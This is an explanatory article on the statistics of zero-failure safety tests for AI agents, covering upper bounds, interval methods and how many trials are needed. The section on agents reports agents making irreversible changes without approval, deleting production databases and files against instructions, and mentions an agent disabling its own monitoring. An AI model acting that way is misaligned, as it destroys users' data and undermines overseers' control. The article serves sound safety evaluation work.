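# What zero observed failures shows about the safety of an AI agent

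## Why no observed failures does not mean no risk

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as editing files, sending email, querying databases or buying things, usually over many steps and with little supervision. Testers check an agent's safety by giving it a set of tasks and reporting how often it takes some unsafe action. Even if they observe no unsafe actions, the agent may still be unsafe.

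Suppose a research team tests a coding agent that tidies folders on a company's machines. The agent completes 100 test runs without deleting a file it should have kept, and the team publishes a violation rate of 0%. The agent could still have a 1% chance of making a wrong deletion on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 100 pass is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so more than a third of teams running this test would publish the same 0%. For an agent that makes a wrong deletion once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%.

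The 100 runs without a failure are still good evidence against a failure rate as high as one in 20, because an agent with that rate would complete all of them without failing only 0.6% of the time. But the result does very little to distinguish an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs from one that never fails, because the first would also complete 100 runs without failing 90% of the time.

### The basic terms

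A *trial* is one run of the agent on one task, which the testers score as failure or no failure. The example has 100 trials, one per task. If the team had instead run ten tasks ten times each, it would need to say whether it counts those as 100 separate trials, because repeated runs of one task tend to have the same result.

A *failure* is the unsafe event the team is counting, and the team should define it before testing starts. Here, a failure means the agent deletes a file it had no authority to delete. Leaving the folder in a mess is poor work, but it doesn't count as a failure.

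The *sample* is the 100 trials the team ran. The *population* is the larger set of tasks that the sample represents, such as every tidying request the company's staff might send. The *failure rate* is the probability that the agent fails a trial drawn from that population. It depends on both the agent and the population, and nobody observes it directly. The published 0% describes only the sample. A *clean record* is a set of trials in which the testers observed no failures. An agent can have a clean record because it did nothing wrong or because the scoring missed what it did.

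A *confidence level* describes how reliable a statistical method is over many uses. For 100 independent trials without a failure, the standard method gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials) at 95% confidence. The 95% means that if many teams tested agents and computed their bounds this way, at least 95 in 100 of them would get a bound at or above their agent's true failure rate. To claim a 95% probability that this particular agent fails less than 3% of the time, we would also need a view on which failure rates were plausible before the test.

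### Four claims that people rest on a clean record

The most modest claim is that the failure rate is below a stated number. A clean record can support this if the trials are independent draws from a named population and the scoring catches the failures that occur, but the number can be large. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine language models as agents in simulated business software, partly to learn whether any model damaged the database on every run of some task. Among the models held back to confirm the result, five pairings of model and task produced damage, and none did so on every run. Zero out of five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 45.1% of damaging pairings producing damage every time. Khurdi therefore claims only that no task in this suite failed every time, not that no such tasks exist.

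The stronger claim that the agent fails less often than some other system requires evidence about both. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell a medical example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue visible on a scan) that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one is given to 167 patients, and none of them reacts. This doesn't show that the new one is safer. If it were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The 95% upper bound on its risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one.

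Zero observed failures in one group can support a comparison if the other group has enough failures. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* gives the example of a randomized trial with no adverse events among treated patients and a moderate number among the controls, which is clear evidence that the treatment protects. However, a pessimistic upper bound for one option is not comparable to an ordinary average for another. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who mix these methods can end up with incoherent assessments.

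Comparing two models' failure rates is also harder than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 harmful prompts. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 1% would almost never get through all 520 without a harmful answer, so the test can detect a rate of that size. But a comparison of two models on the same number of prompts has only a 22.6% chance of detecting that one produces harm half as often as the other.

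The claim that matters most to a buyer is that the deployed agent will cause no failures for some period. This depends on *exposure*, which is how many times the agent is used in that period. If the folder-tidying agent makes a wrong deletion in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, it has about a 90% chance of passing the 100-task test. But if staff send it 1,000 requests a month, the chance of a month without a wrong deletion is about 37%, and at 10,000 requests a month it is roughly 1 in 22,000.

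So a claim about a period requires a failure rate that is small relative to the exposure, and a reason to think the deployed tasks resemble the tested ones. Kaur uses a simple example to show why the second requirement is necessary. Suppose every failure happens on one kind of request, which the test almost never includes but users send constantly. The agent can then have a clean test record of any length and still fail on nearly every real request. A clean record on one population of requests therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in another unless something links the two.

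No number of clean trials can establish that failure is impossible, because some failure rate above zero is always low enough to make a clean record likely. A single confirmed failure, however, would disprove that claim. Kaur similarly argues that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it, while the absence of such outputs is little evidence about whether another way of prompting would produce one.

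*Missing data as data* allows a near exception when almost everyone has been asked. If 99% of a city's residents truthfully report no burglary, it is reasonable to think there were few or none. There is no fixed list of requests to an agent, so testers cannot check almost all of them. A claim that a failure is impossible has to rest on how the system works. For example, an agent cannot delete files if its account has no permission to delete them and it has no other route to them. An engineer establishes this by inspecting the permissions, and counting runs adds little.

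### Where the question comes from

The classic treatment is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Their examples, as Winkler and colleagues list them, include a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline that has never had a fatality. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates the medical literature's first discussion of the rule for computing the bound to 1975.

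Medicine needed the rule because serious complications are rare and most studies are small. Kaur recalls that in early drug approvals, the absence of adverse events in small trials was taken as evidence of safety, and names thalidomide among the failures that followed. By the 1990s keyhole surgery was growing rapidly, and surgeons were reporting series with no deaths, some with no complications of any kind. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, re-examined well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder removals. None of the series included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds Eypasch and colleagues computed for the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations for one series to 12 in 100 for another. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare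 such an operation the method of choice on the basis of a single study.

Medicine kept using trials but became stricter about what each one could show. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, tells them that when a study found no serious adverse effects, they should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. These questions apply almost unchanged to AI agents.

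### Why agents make it pressing

Conventional software usually does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, so passing a test once is strong evidence that it will handle that input correctly again. An AI agent can respond differently each time because its language model generates text by drawing each piece from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely piece and so produce the same output every time.

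An AI agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, with each configuration attempting the same 500 programming tasks ten times. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst pass of the same configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, because the hardware and software that run the model introduce small numerical differences. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then reached different solutions.

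*ContractBench* (2026) is evidence that careful engineering can reduce variation between runs. It used a simulated clock, fixed random seeds and temperature 0, and 86.6% of model-task pairs gave identical results over three runs. But three runs will usually miss a rare failure. An agent that fails a task once in 100 runs will still give three identical results 97% of the time.

Those two studies mostly concern whether agents complete their tasks, but unsafe actions also vary from run to run. Khurdi compared the full database before and after each run. Across 13 pairings of model and task in which damage occurred, a single run caused no damage 80% of the time on average. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, made an irreversible change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a tester would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no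 damage below 5%. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage that occurs in some runs and not others, so the 80% figure is not an estimate for everyday work.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 110 harmless-looking office requests with a hidden way to go wrong, such as booking a meeting about an employee's departure without revealing the departure in a shared calendar. Each agent tried each task five times. GPT-6 Astra avoided violations in all five attempts on 72.7% of the tasks, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did so on only 9.1%. DeepSeek completed at least one attempt safely on 51.8% of the tasks, so on about 43% of them a single run could have been safe or unsafe. Agents would probably handle a larger share of ordinary office tasks safely, because Li and colleagues started from tasks on which an earlier model had already behaved unsafely.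 In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests agents under attack, the share of scenarios with at least one failure rose for every model as the testers added repeat runs. That share cannot fall as runs are added, but it could have stayed flat for the better models.

Many of an agent's mistakes are also permanent. A user can ask a chatbot to try again after a bad answer, but a deleted file may be gone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding assistant from Replit deleted an entire production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. In a real case similar to the folder-tidying example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due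 to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a kind of link between folders. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a television show's finished season. When a single failure can do this much damage, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high, and 100 trials at that rate will usually show no failures.

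People use agents so much that even a low failure rate can produce many failures. One Anthropic study of Claude Code used about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. One failure per 1,000 sessions would mean about 400 failures in that set. An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks will fail about ten times in a million.

Older safety-critical fields consider severity and exposure when they set their targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody should copy that figure for agents, because a flight hour is different from an agent task and most wrong deletions are less severe than a plane crash. But 100 clean trials cannot exclude even a failure rate of 1 in 50, because an agent with that rate would still complete 100 trials without a failure about 13%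 of the time.

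## Computing the highest failure rate a clean record leaves open

An agent's chance of completing 100 trials without a failure is 13% if its failure rate is one in 50, and 0.6% if its failure rate is one in 20. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate between these two at which the chance of a clean record is exactly 5%. An agent with any higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

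### Deriving the bound

Let $p$ be the failure rate and $n$ the number of trials. The agent passes one trial with probability $1-p$. If the trials are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the exact bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$1-p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 trials, $0.05^{1/100}$ is 0.9705, so the bound is 2.95%.

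The rule of three approximates this with arithmetic people can do in their heads. Taking logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so $p$ is about $2.996/n$, or roughly $3/n$. Both approximations slightly raise the answer, so the rule never gives a bound that is too low.

| Trials, none with a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
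|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) note in *The First Positive* that with more than 30 trials the rule agrees with the exact calculation to about the nearest percentage point. With fewer trials, the exact formula is better.

Kaur applies the exact formula to the prompt sets that AI developers use to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%, or about one in 701. As Kaur points out, a laboratory that has run the test already has everything it needs to report these bounds.

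### Other confidence levels, and what one failure does

The exact bound is the zero-failure case of a general method that the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. For any number of observed failures, their upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%. With no failures, that chance is $(1-p)^n$, as above. With exactly one failure, the equation becomes

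$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

and the solution is about $4.74/n$. A single failure in 100 trials therefore raises the bound from 2.95% to 4.66%.

Testers who want a different confidence level only need to change the constant. For a clean record, the constant is $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of error they accept (0.05 for 95% confidence).

| Result and type of bound | Constant to divide by $n$ | Exact bound for 100 trials |
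|---|---|---|
| No failures, 90% one-sided | 2.30 | 2.28% |
| No failures, 95% one-sided | 3.00 | 2.95% |
| No failures, 95% two-sided | 3.69 | 3.62% |
| No failures, 99% one-sided | 4.61 | 4.50% |
| One failure, 95% one-sided | 4.74 | 4.66% |

The two-sided 95% interval causes confusion because it gives 97.5% confidence when there are no failures. GraphPad, a statistics software company, explains this in *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*. The interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures, the lower limit is zero, and the true failure rate can't be below zero, so only the upper limit can be wrong.

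The two versions give different upper bounds for the same data. For 998 trials without an event, *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a one-sided bound of 0.300% and a two-sided bound of 0.369%. If two papers report clean records of the same length but use different versions, a reader could mistake the difference for a difference in safety. Statistical software usually returns the two-sided version by default, but the user can get the 95% one-sided bound by requesting a 90% two-sided exact interval and taking its upper limit.

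### Why the usual error bars vanish

Most published error bars come from the normal approximation, which treats the observed failure share as if it varied from sample to sample along a bell curve. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of failures, the 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With no failures, $\hat{p}$ and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whether the team ran 10 trials or 10,000. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, avoids this formula partly because it implies certainty whenever testers observe no events.

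Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that for any fixed number of trials, the share of the formula's intervals that contain the true rate falls towards zero as the true rate does. If an agent has a failure rate of 0.5%, about 61% of 100-trial tests will show no failures. For each of those tests, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

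Running more trials doesn't steadily fix this. At the same 0.5% rate, Brown and colleagues found that the 95% interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. It drops because, from 592 trials on, a test with exactly one failure also produces an interval that ends below 0.5%.

The bootstrap has the same problem when no failures are observed. This method draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the failure rate varies between them. If every observed trial was a pass, every new sample contains only passes, so the measured variation is zero.

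*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) has a useful example because its researchers knew the true rate. On one type of task, a scheduler had exactly a 1 in 70 chance of success, or 1.43%. It had no successes in 256 runs, which happens about 2.5% of the time. The bootstrap gave a band of zero width. (The rare event here was a success, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap's also fell short of 95%. The researchers drew the true success rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so most were far from either extreme. The approximation works best for such rates, and less well for an agent that rarely fails, whose success rate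 is close to 100%.

### The Wilson interval

Many papers that avoid the normal approximation use the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It still relies on a bell curve, but it computes the expected variation from each candidate failure rate instead of from the observed share. A candidate rate belongs in the interval if the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of it. With no failures, the highest such rate satisfies

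$$p = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{3.84}{n+3.84}$$

where 3.84 is $1.96^2$. For 100 trials this gives 3.70%. In the example with the known rate of 1.43%, the Wilson limit was 1.48%, which just covers the truth. The researchers acknowledge that they added the Wilson intervals after seeing how sparse the results were. It's better to choose the formula before testing, because otherwise a team can pick whichever one gives the answer it prefers.

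Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson to Clopper–Pearson because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, uses Wilson for the same reason. But this advantage mostly disappears for a clean record. With ten trials and no failures, the two-sided Wilson limit is 27.8% and the Clopper–Pearson limit is 30.8%. From about 46 trials onwards, the Wilson limit is higher, and with 100 trials the limits are 3.70% for Wilson and 3.62% for Clopper–Pearson.

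A one-sided 95% Wilson bound is lower because it replaces 3.84 with 2.71. For 100 trials it gives 2.63%, compared with the exact 2.95%. However, an agent with a failure rate just above 2.63% would still produce a clean record almost 7% of the time, so the bound provides slightly less than 95% confidence. The exact formula is just as easy to compute when there are no failures, and it provides the full 95%.

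With any of these formulas, $n$ should include only trials in which the failure could have happened. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested whether its checks would accept defective versions of the control loops that run agents. Of 271 altered loops, 209 were defective, and the checks accepted none of those. An earlier version of the paper computed the Wilson limit from all 271 and got 1.4%. But accepting a working loop is not a failure, so $n$ should be 209, which gives a limit of 1.8%. Similarly, a team that tests for wrong deletions shouldn't count trials in which the agent had no files it could delete.

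### How to read the 95%

The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound above the true failure rate. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* illustrates this with a simulated production line. Each run inspected items until the first defect, then applied the rule of three to the number of good items before it. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of three defect rates, about 95% of the bounds were above the true rate. A bound was too low only when chance produced an unusually long run of good items. When inspection stopped halfway to the first defect, more than 99.7% of the bounds were above the true rate.

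A clean record sometimes gives a bound that is below the true failure rate. In the example with 256 runs and a true rate of 1.43%, the exact one-sided bound would be 1.16%. The method allows this to happen up to 5% of the time, even when the calculation is correct.

Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread a 95% confidence interval as a 95% probability about the case at hand. Suppose a company's agents all have a failure rate of 5%, and it tests each one 100 times. About 0.6% of the agents will have clean records, and each of those will get an upper bound of 2.95%, so anyone looking only at the clean records would be wrong every time. The method is still reliable overall, because almost all the other agents show enough failures to get a bound above 5%.

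The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. If a team tests an agent 20 times without a failure, the bound is 14%. After 300 tests without a failure, it is 1%, although the agent hasn't changed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* makes the same point about surgery: a small series of operations has a higher upper limit than a large one, but that doesn't mean the operations were more dangerous. If the bound is 3% and the agent is expected to handle 1,000 requests, the test hasn't ruled out an average of 30 failures, but that isn't a forecast of 30.

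Using the bound as an estimate can even make a decision less cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. If doctors treat that limit as the actual rate, they calculate a 1.8% chance that the baby has the disorder. That is about a third of the 5.3% they get with a best estimate of the false-positive rate, based on both the record and expert opinion.

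### Several kinds of failure

Testers usually look for more than one kind of failure. Suppose the folder-tidying team checks every trial for wrong deletions, leaked files and unauthorised emails, and finds none. If the team counts any of the three as a failure, its record is still clean, so $3/n$ is an upper bound on the share of trials with at least one of them. No single kind can be more common than all three together, so the same bound applies to each kind. This works for a list of any length.

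Adding three separate bounds would give $9/n$, which is needlessly high. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5% level requires.

The calculation is different if the team tests each kind of failure on its own set of trials, because 95% confidence in each upper bound does not give 95% confidence that all of them are correct. Suppose there are 100 kinds, each with a true rate of 0.4%, and the team runs 1,000 trials for each. Any one set has a 1.8% chance of having no failures, but there is an 84% chance that at least one of the 100 sets will have none. The team would then give that kind an upper bound of 0.3%, below the true rate of 0.4%.

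The standard remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among the $m$ kinds:

$$(1-p)^n = \frac{0.05}{m}, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{\ln(m/0.05)}{n}$$

With 100 kinds and 1,000 trials per kind, the bound for each clean set is $\ln 2{,}000 / 1{,}000 \approx 7.6 / 1{,}000$, or 0.76%, instead of 0.30%. The method then has at least a 95% chance of producing no false bound among these sets. The correction grows slowly with the number of kinds, so covering 100 instead of one makes each bound only about 2.5 times as high.

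If all 100 sets are clean, the team can make a stronger claim by bounding $S$, the sum of the 100 failure rates. The chance that every set is clean is at most $e^{-nS}$, which is below 5% once $S$ is more than $3/n$. So $3/n$ is an upper bound on the sum, and therefore on every individual rate. The team needs the larger constant when some kinds of failure have occurred and it wants bounds on the others.

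*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem when testers check for every kind of failure on the same trials. The goal is an upper bound on the *maximum unseen probability*, the highest rate among the kinds that have not yet appeared. For a known list of kinds, the simplest valid bound is again $\ln(m/0.05)/n$, where $m$ is the length of the whole list.

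Counting only the kinds a team hasn't seen would give a smaller bound, but Colombi and colleagues explain that it would be less reliable than stated, because chance helped decide which kinds those are. They derive a tighter bound that uses how often each kind appeared. They also prove that no method valid in every case can do much better in general than $\ln(k/0.05)/n$, where $k$ is the number of unseen kinds.

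People testing an agent often can't list every kind of failure in advance. Colombi and colleagues prove that, in that case, a useful bound can't depend only on the number of trials and the confidence level. With enough kinds of failure, some fairly common ones will go unseen by chance.

Colombi and colleagues' solution is to use the total number of failures as well. If failures are rare overall, only a few kinds can be common individually. Suppose a team sees 50 failures of various kinds in 1,000 trials. Without any list, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.6% for every unseen kind, which is lower than the 0.76% from correcting for a list of 100. In their simulations, the bounds held in close to 100% of cases, so they are still somewhat cautious. The analysis assumes that different kinds of failure occur independently, which is doubtful for an agent that misunderstands a request and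 then makes several mistakes in the same run.

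## Choosing how many trials to run

A team planning a test should first decide how much harm it can tolerate and work out the failure rate that would cause that much. It can then use the upper-bound formula in reverse to calculate how many trials without a failure would exclude that rate. If the team instead starts with a convenient number of trials, such as 100, the test may not exclude that rate even if no failures occur.

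### From tolerable harm to a number of trials

The highest tolerable failure rate is the number of failures the team can accept over some period, divided by the number of requests the agent receives in that period. If staff send the folder-tidying agent 1,000 requests a month and the team can accept one wrong deletion every ten months, the rate is 1 in 10,000 requests.

Civil aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for each critical system on an aircraft makes sense in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply it to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. If a system fails at exactly the permitted rate, there is about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system somewhere in the fleet. They think this is a reasonable requirement, since each aircraft is likely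 to have many such systems.

Once the team has a rate $p$ to exclude, solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $n$ gives the number of clean trials:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The team rounds up the exact result. The table also gives the cost at an assumed 50 cents per run, and the time if each run takes five minutes and the team runs 100 at once.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials needed | Cost | Time |
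|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $150 | 15 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $1,500 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $15,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $150,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | $1.5 million | 104 days |

The price of a trial varies a lot. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that configure computer networks. One task took about 42,000 tokens (the word fragments that model providers charge for) when the agent had a purpose-built interface, and about 375,000 when it typed raw commands. At $2 per million tokens, that is about 8 cents or 75 cents per run. Running more trials at once may not be possible. In this study, the account with the model provider limited parallel runs more than the researchers' own server did.

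Scoring the runs can cost more than running the agent. If a person needs two minutes to check each run, checking 3 million runs takes about 100,000 hours.

### The chance of certifying a bad agent

The *false certification probability* is the chance that an agent with an unacceptable failure rate $p$ completes $n$ trials without failing, which is $(1-p)^n$. The numbers of trials in the table keep this probability below 5%.

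Kaur calculates this probability for several test sizes. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, a model that fails at that rate has a 59.4% chance of a clean record on 520 prompts, 12.2% on 2,100 and 0.7% on 5,000. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is still 36.8% on 10,000 prompts.

To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a team needs 4,603 clean trials if it wants a 1% false certification probability, compared with 2,995 for 5%. Kaur proposes choosing the standard of evidence by comparing the harm from deploying an unsafe model with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If the first is 100 times the second, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before the test, deployment is worthwhile only if the test lowers the odds that the model is unsafe to 1 to 100 or less.

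The number of trials this takes depends on what "safe" means. If an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 trials and a safe one never fails, Kaur's formula requires 4,603 clean trials. If the safe model instead fails half as often as the unsafe one, the formula requires 9,204, and the safe model would complete that many without a failure only about 1% of the time. A zero-failure test is therefore a poor way to distinguish two failure rates that are close together.

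### One case in full

Suppose people use an agent 1 million times a month, and its operator tolerates an average of at most one serious failure a month, or one per million uses. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 3 million trials without a serious failure, as many runs as users make in three months. At 50 cents per run, the trials would cost $1.5 million.

However, an agent that averages one failure a month will have two or more in about 26% of months. The operator may have meant something stricter, and the number of trials rises quickly if so:

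| What the operator wants | Highest tolerable rate | Clean trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average of at most one failure a month | 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| At most one failure in 95% of months | 1 in 2.8 million | 8.4 million | $4.2 million |
| No failures in 95% of months | 1 in 19.5 million | 58.4 million | $29 million |

An operator with $15,000 can run about 30,000 trials. If none of them fails, the operator can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which would mean 100 serious failures a month. That rate is a hundred times what the operator can accept, so plain testing can't support the claim on that budget.

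The operator could instead change the system so that it can tolerate a higher failure rate from the agent. Suppose a reviewer must approve every serious action and catches 99% of the wrong ones. The agent can then attempt one wrong action in 10,000 uses while the system still averages one failure a month, so the agent needs 29,956 clean trials. The operator must test the reviewer too. If the reviewer catches all of 299 wrong actions, the upper bound on the share missed is 1%. This bound holds only if those 299 resemble the mistakes the agent really makes. The bounds for the agent and the reviewer each have a 5% chance of being wrong.

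### Steps, tasks and the unit of the claim

Agents take many steps per task, and a small risk at each step adds up. If each step has an independent probability $p$ of causing a failure, a task of $T$ steps has at least one failure with probability

$$1-(1-p)^T$$

If each step has a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure, a 50-step task fails 4.9% of the time. To keep the risk per task at 1 in 1,000, the risk per step has to be about 1 in 50,000.

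Suppose a team runs 100 tasks of 50 steps each and sees no failures. It could count 5,000 clean steps and report an upper bound of 0.06% on the risk per step. But a user who assigns a whole task cares about the risk per task. Putting 0.06% into the formula with $T = 50$ gives a bound of 2.95% per task, the same as the bound from 100 clean tasks, so counting steps adds no evidence.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use this formula to convert the permitted failure probability for a whole flight into one for a single input. Their example is a flight-control program that processes ten inputs a second and is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The program handles 360,000 inputs on that flight, so the permitted failure probability per input is about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

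The conversion assumes that every input or step is equally risky, which is doubtful for many agents. The folder-tidying agent might spend 45 steps reading files and five deleting them, so a test with many short tasks would include plenty of steps but few deletions. It's safer to run whole tasks and make the claim about those.

### A good agent can fail the test

A zero-failure test makes a bad agent unlikely to pass, but it also rejects many good ones. Suppose a team wants to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and requires 2,995 trials without a failure. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs on average has half that failure rate, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance.

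For a 95% chance of passing, the agent needs a true rate of about 1 in 58,000. This is 58 times lower than the rate the test is meant to exclude, and the ratio is almost the same for any small rate:

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58$$

A team can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing one or two failures. Under each of the three plans below, an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of passing.

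| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 10,000 | True rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% | 1 in 58,000 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% | 1 in 13,300 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% | 1 in 7,700 |

Allowing one failure requires 58% more trials, but the agent needs to be only about 13 times better than the limit to pass reliably. With two failures allowed, it needs to be about eight times better. If the team expects its agent to be only slightly better than the limit, none of these plans has enough trials for it to pass reliably.

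*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows the same trade-off for tests that run until a set number of failures, then accept or reject the system based on how long that took. In the paper's example, the good system fails a tenth as often as the bad one, and the test may reject the good system only 5% of the time. If the test ends at the first failure, it accepts the bad system more than half the time. Waiting for the second failure cuts that to about 10%, and waiting for the third cuts it to about 2%.

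Allowing failures isn't reckless, even when each one is serious, because the plans all exclude the same failure rate and a failure in a sandbox harms nobody. But if a single failure would show that the agent has an intolerable flaw, such as a willingness to disable its own monitoring, the team shouldn't deploy it just because the plan allowed one.

The team has to choose its plan before testing. Suppose it plans for 2,995 clean trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742 trials in the hope of seeing no more. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The team can still stop early to reject an agent, so bad agents need few trials. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 50 will fail a zero-failure test after 50 runs on average.

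### What reliability engineers concluded

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago when software began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester who starts with no view about a program's reliability should believe after it runs for a time $t_0$ without failing. In their model, the chance that it survives a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

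A program that has run for some time without a failure has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again without one. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years, while the tester watched. For an agent with 1 million uses a month, 3 million trials without a failure would give a 75% chance that the next month is free of failures.

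Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in 1993. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight averages about 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because each included expensive hardware.

Fixing the software after each failure doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which engineers did this. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini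 see another long run without failures as the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't. A team that changes its agent after a failure should therefore restart its count of failure-free trials from zero.

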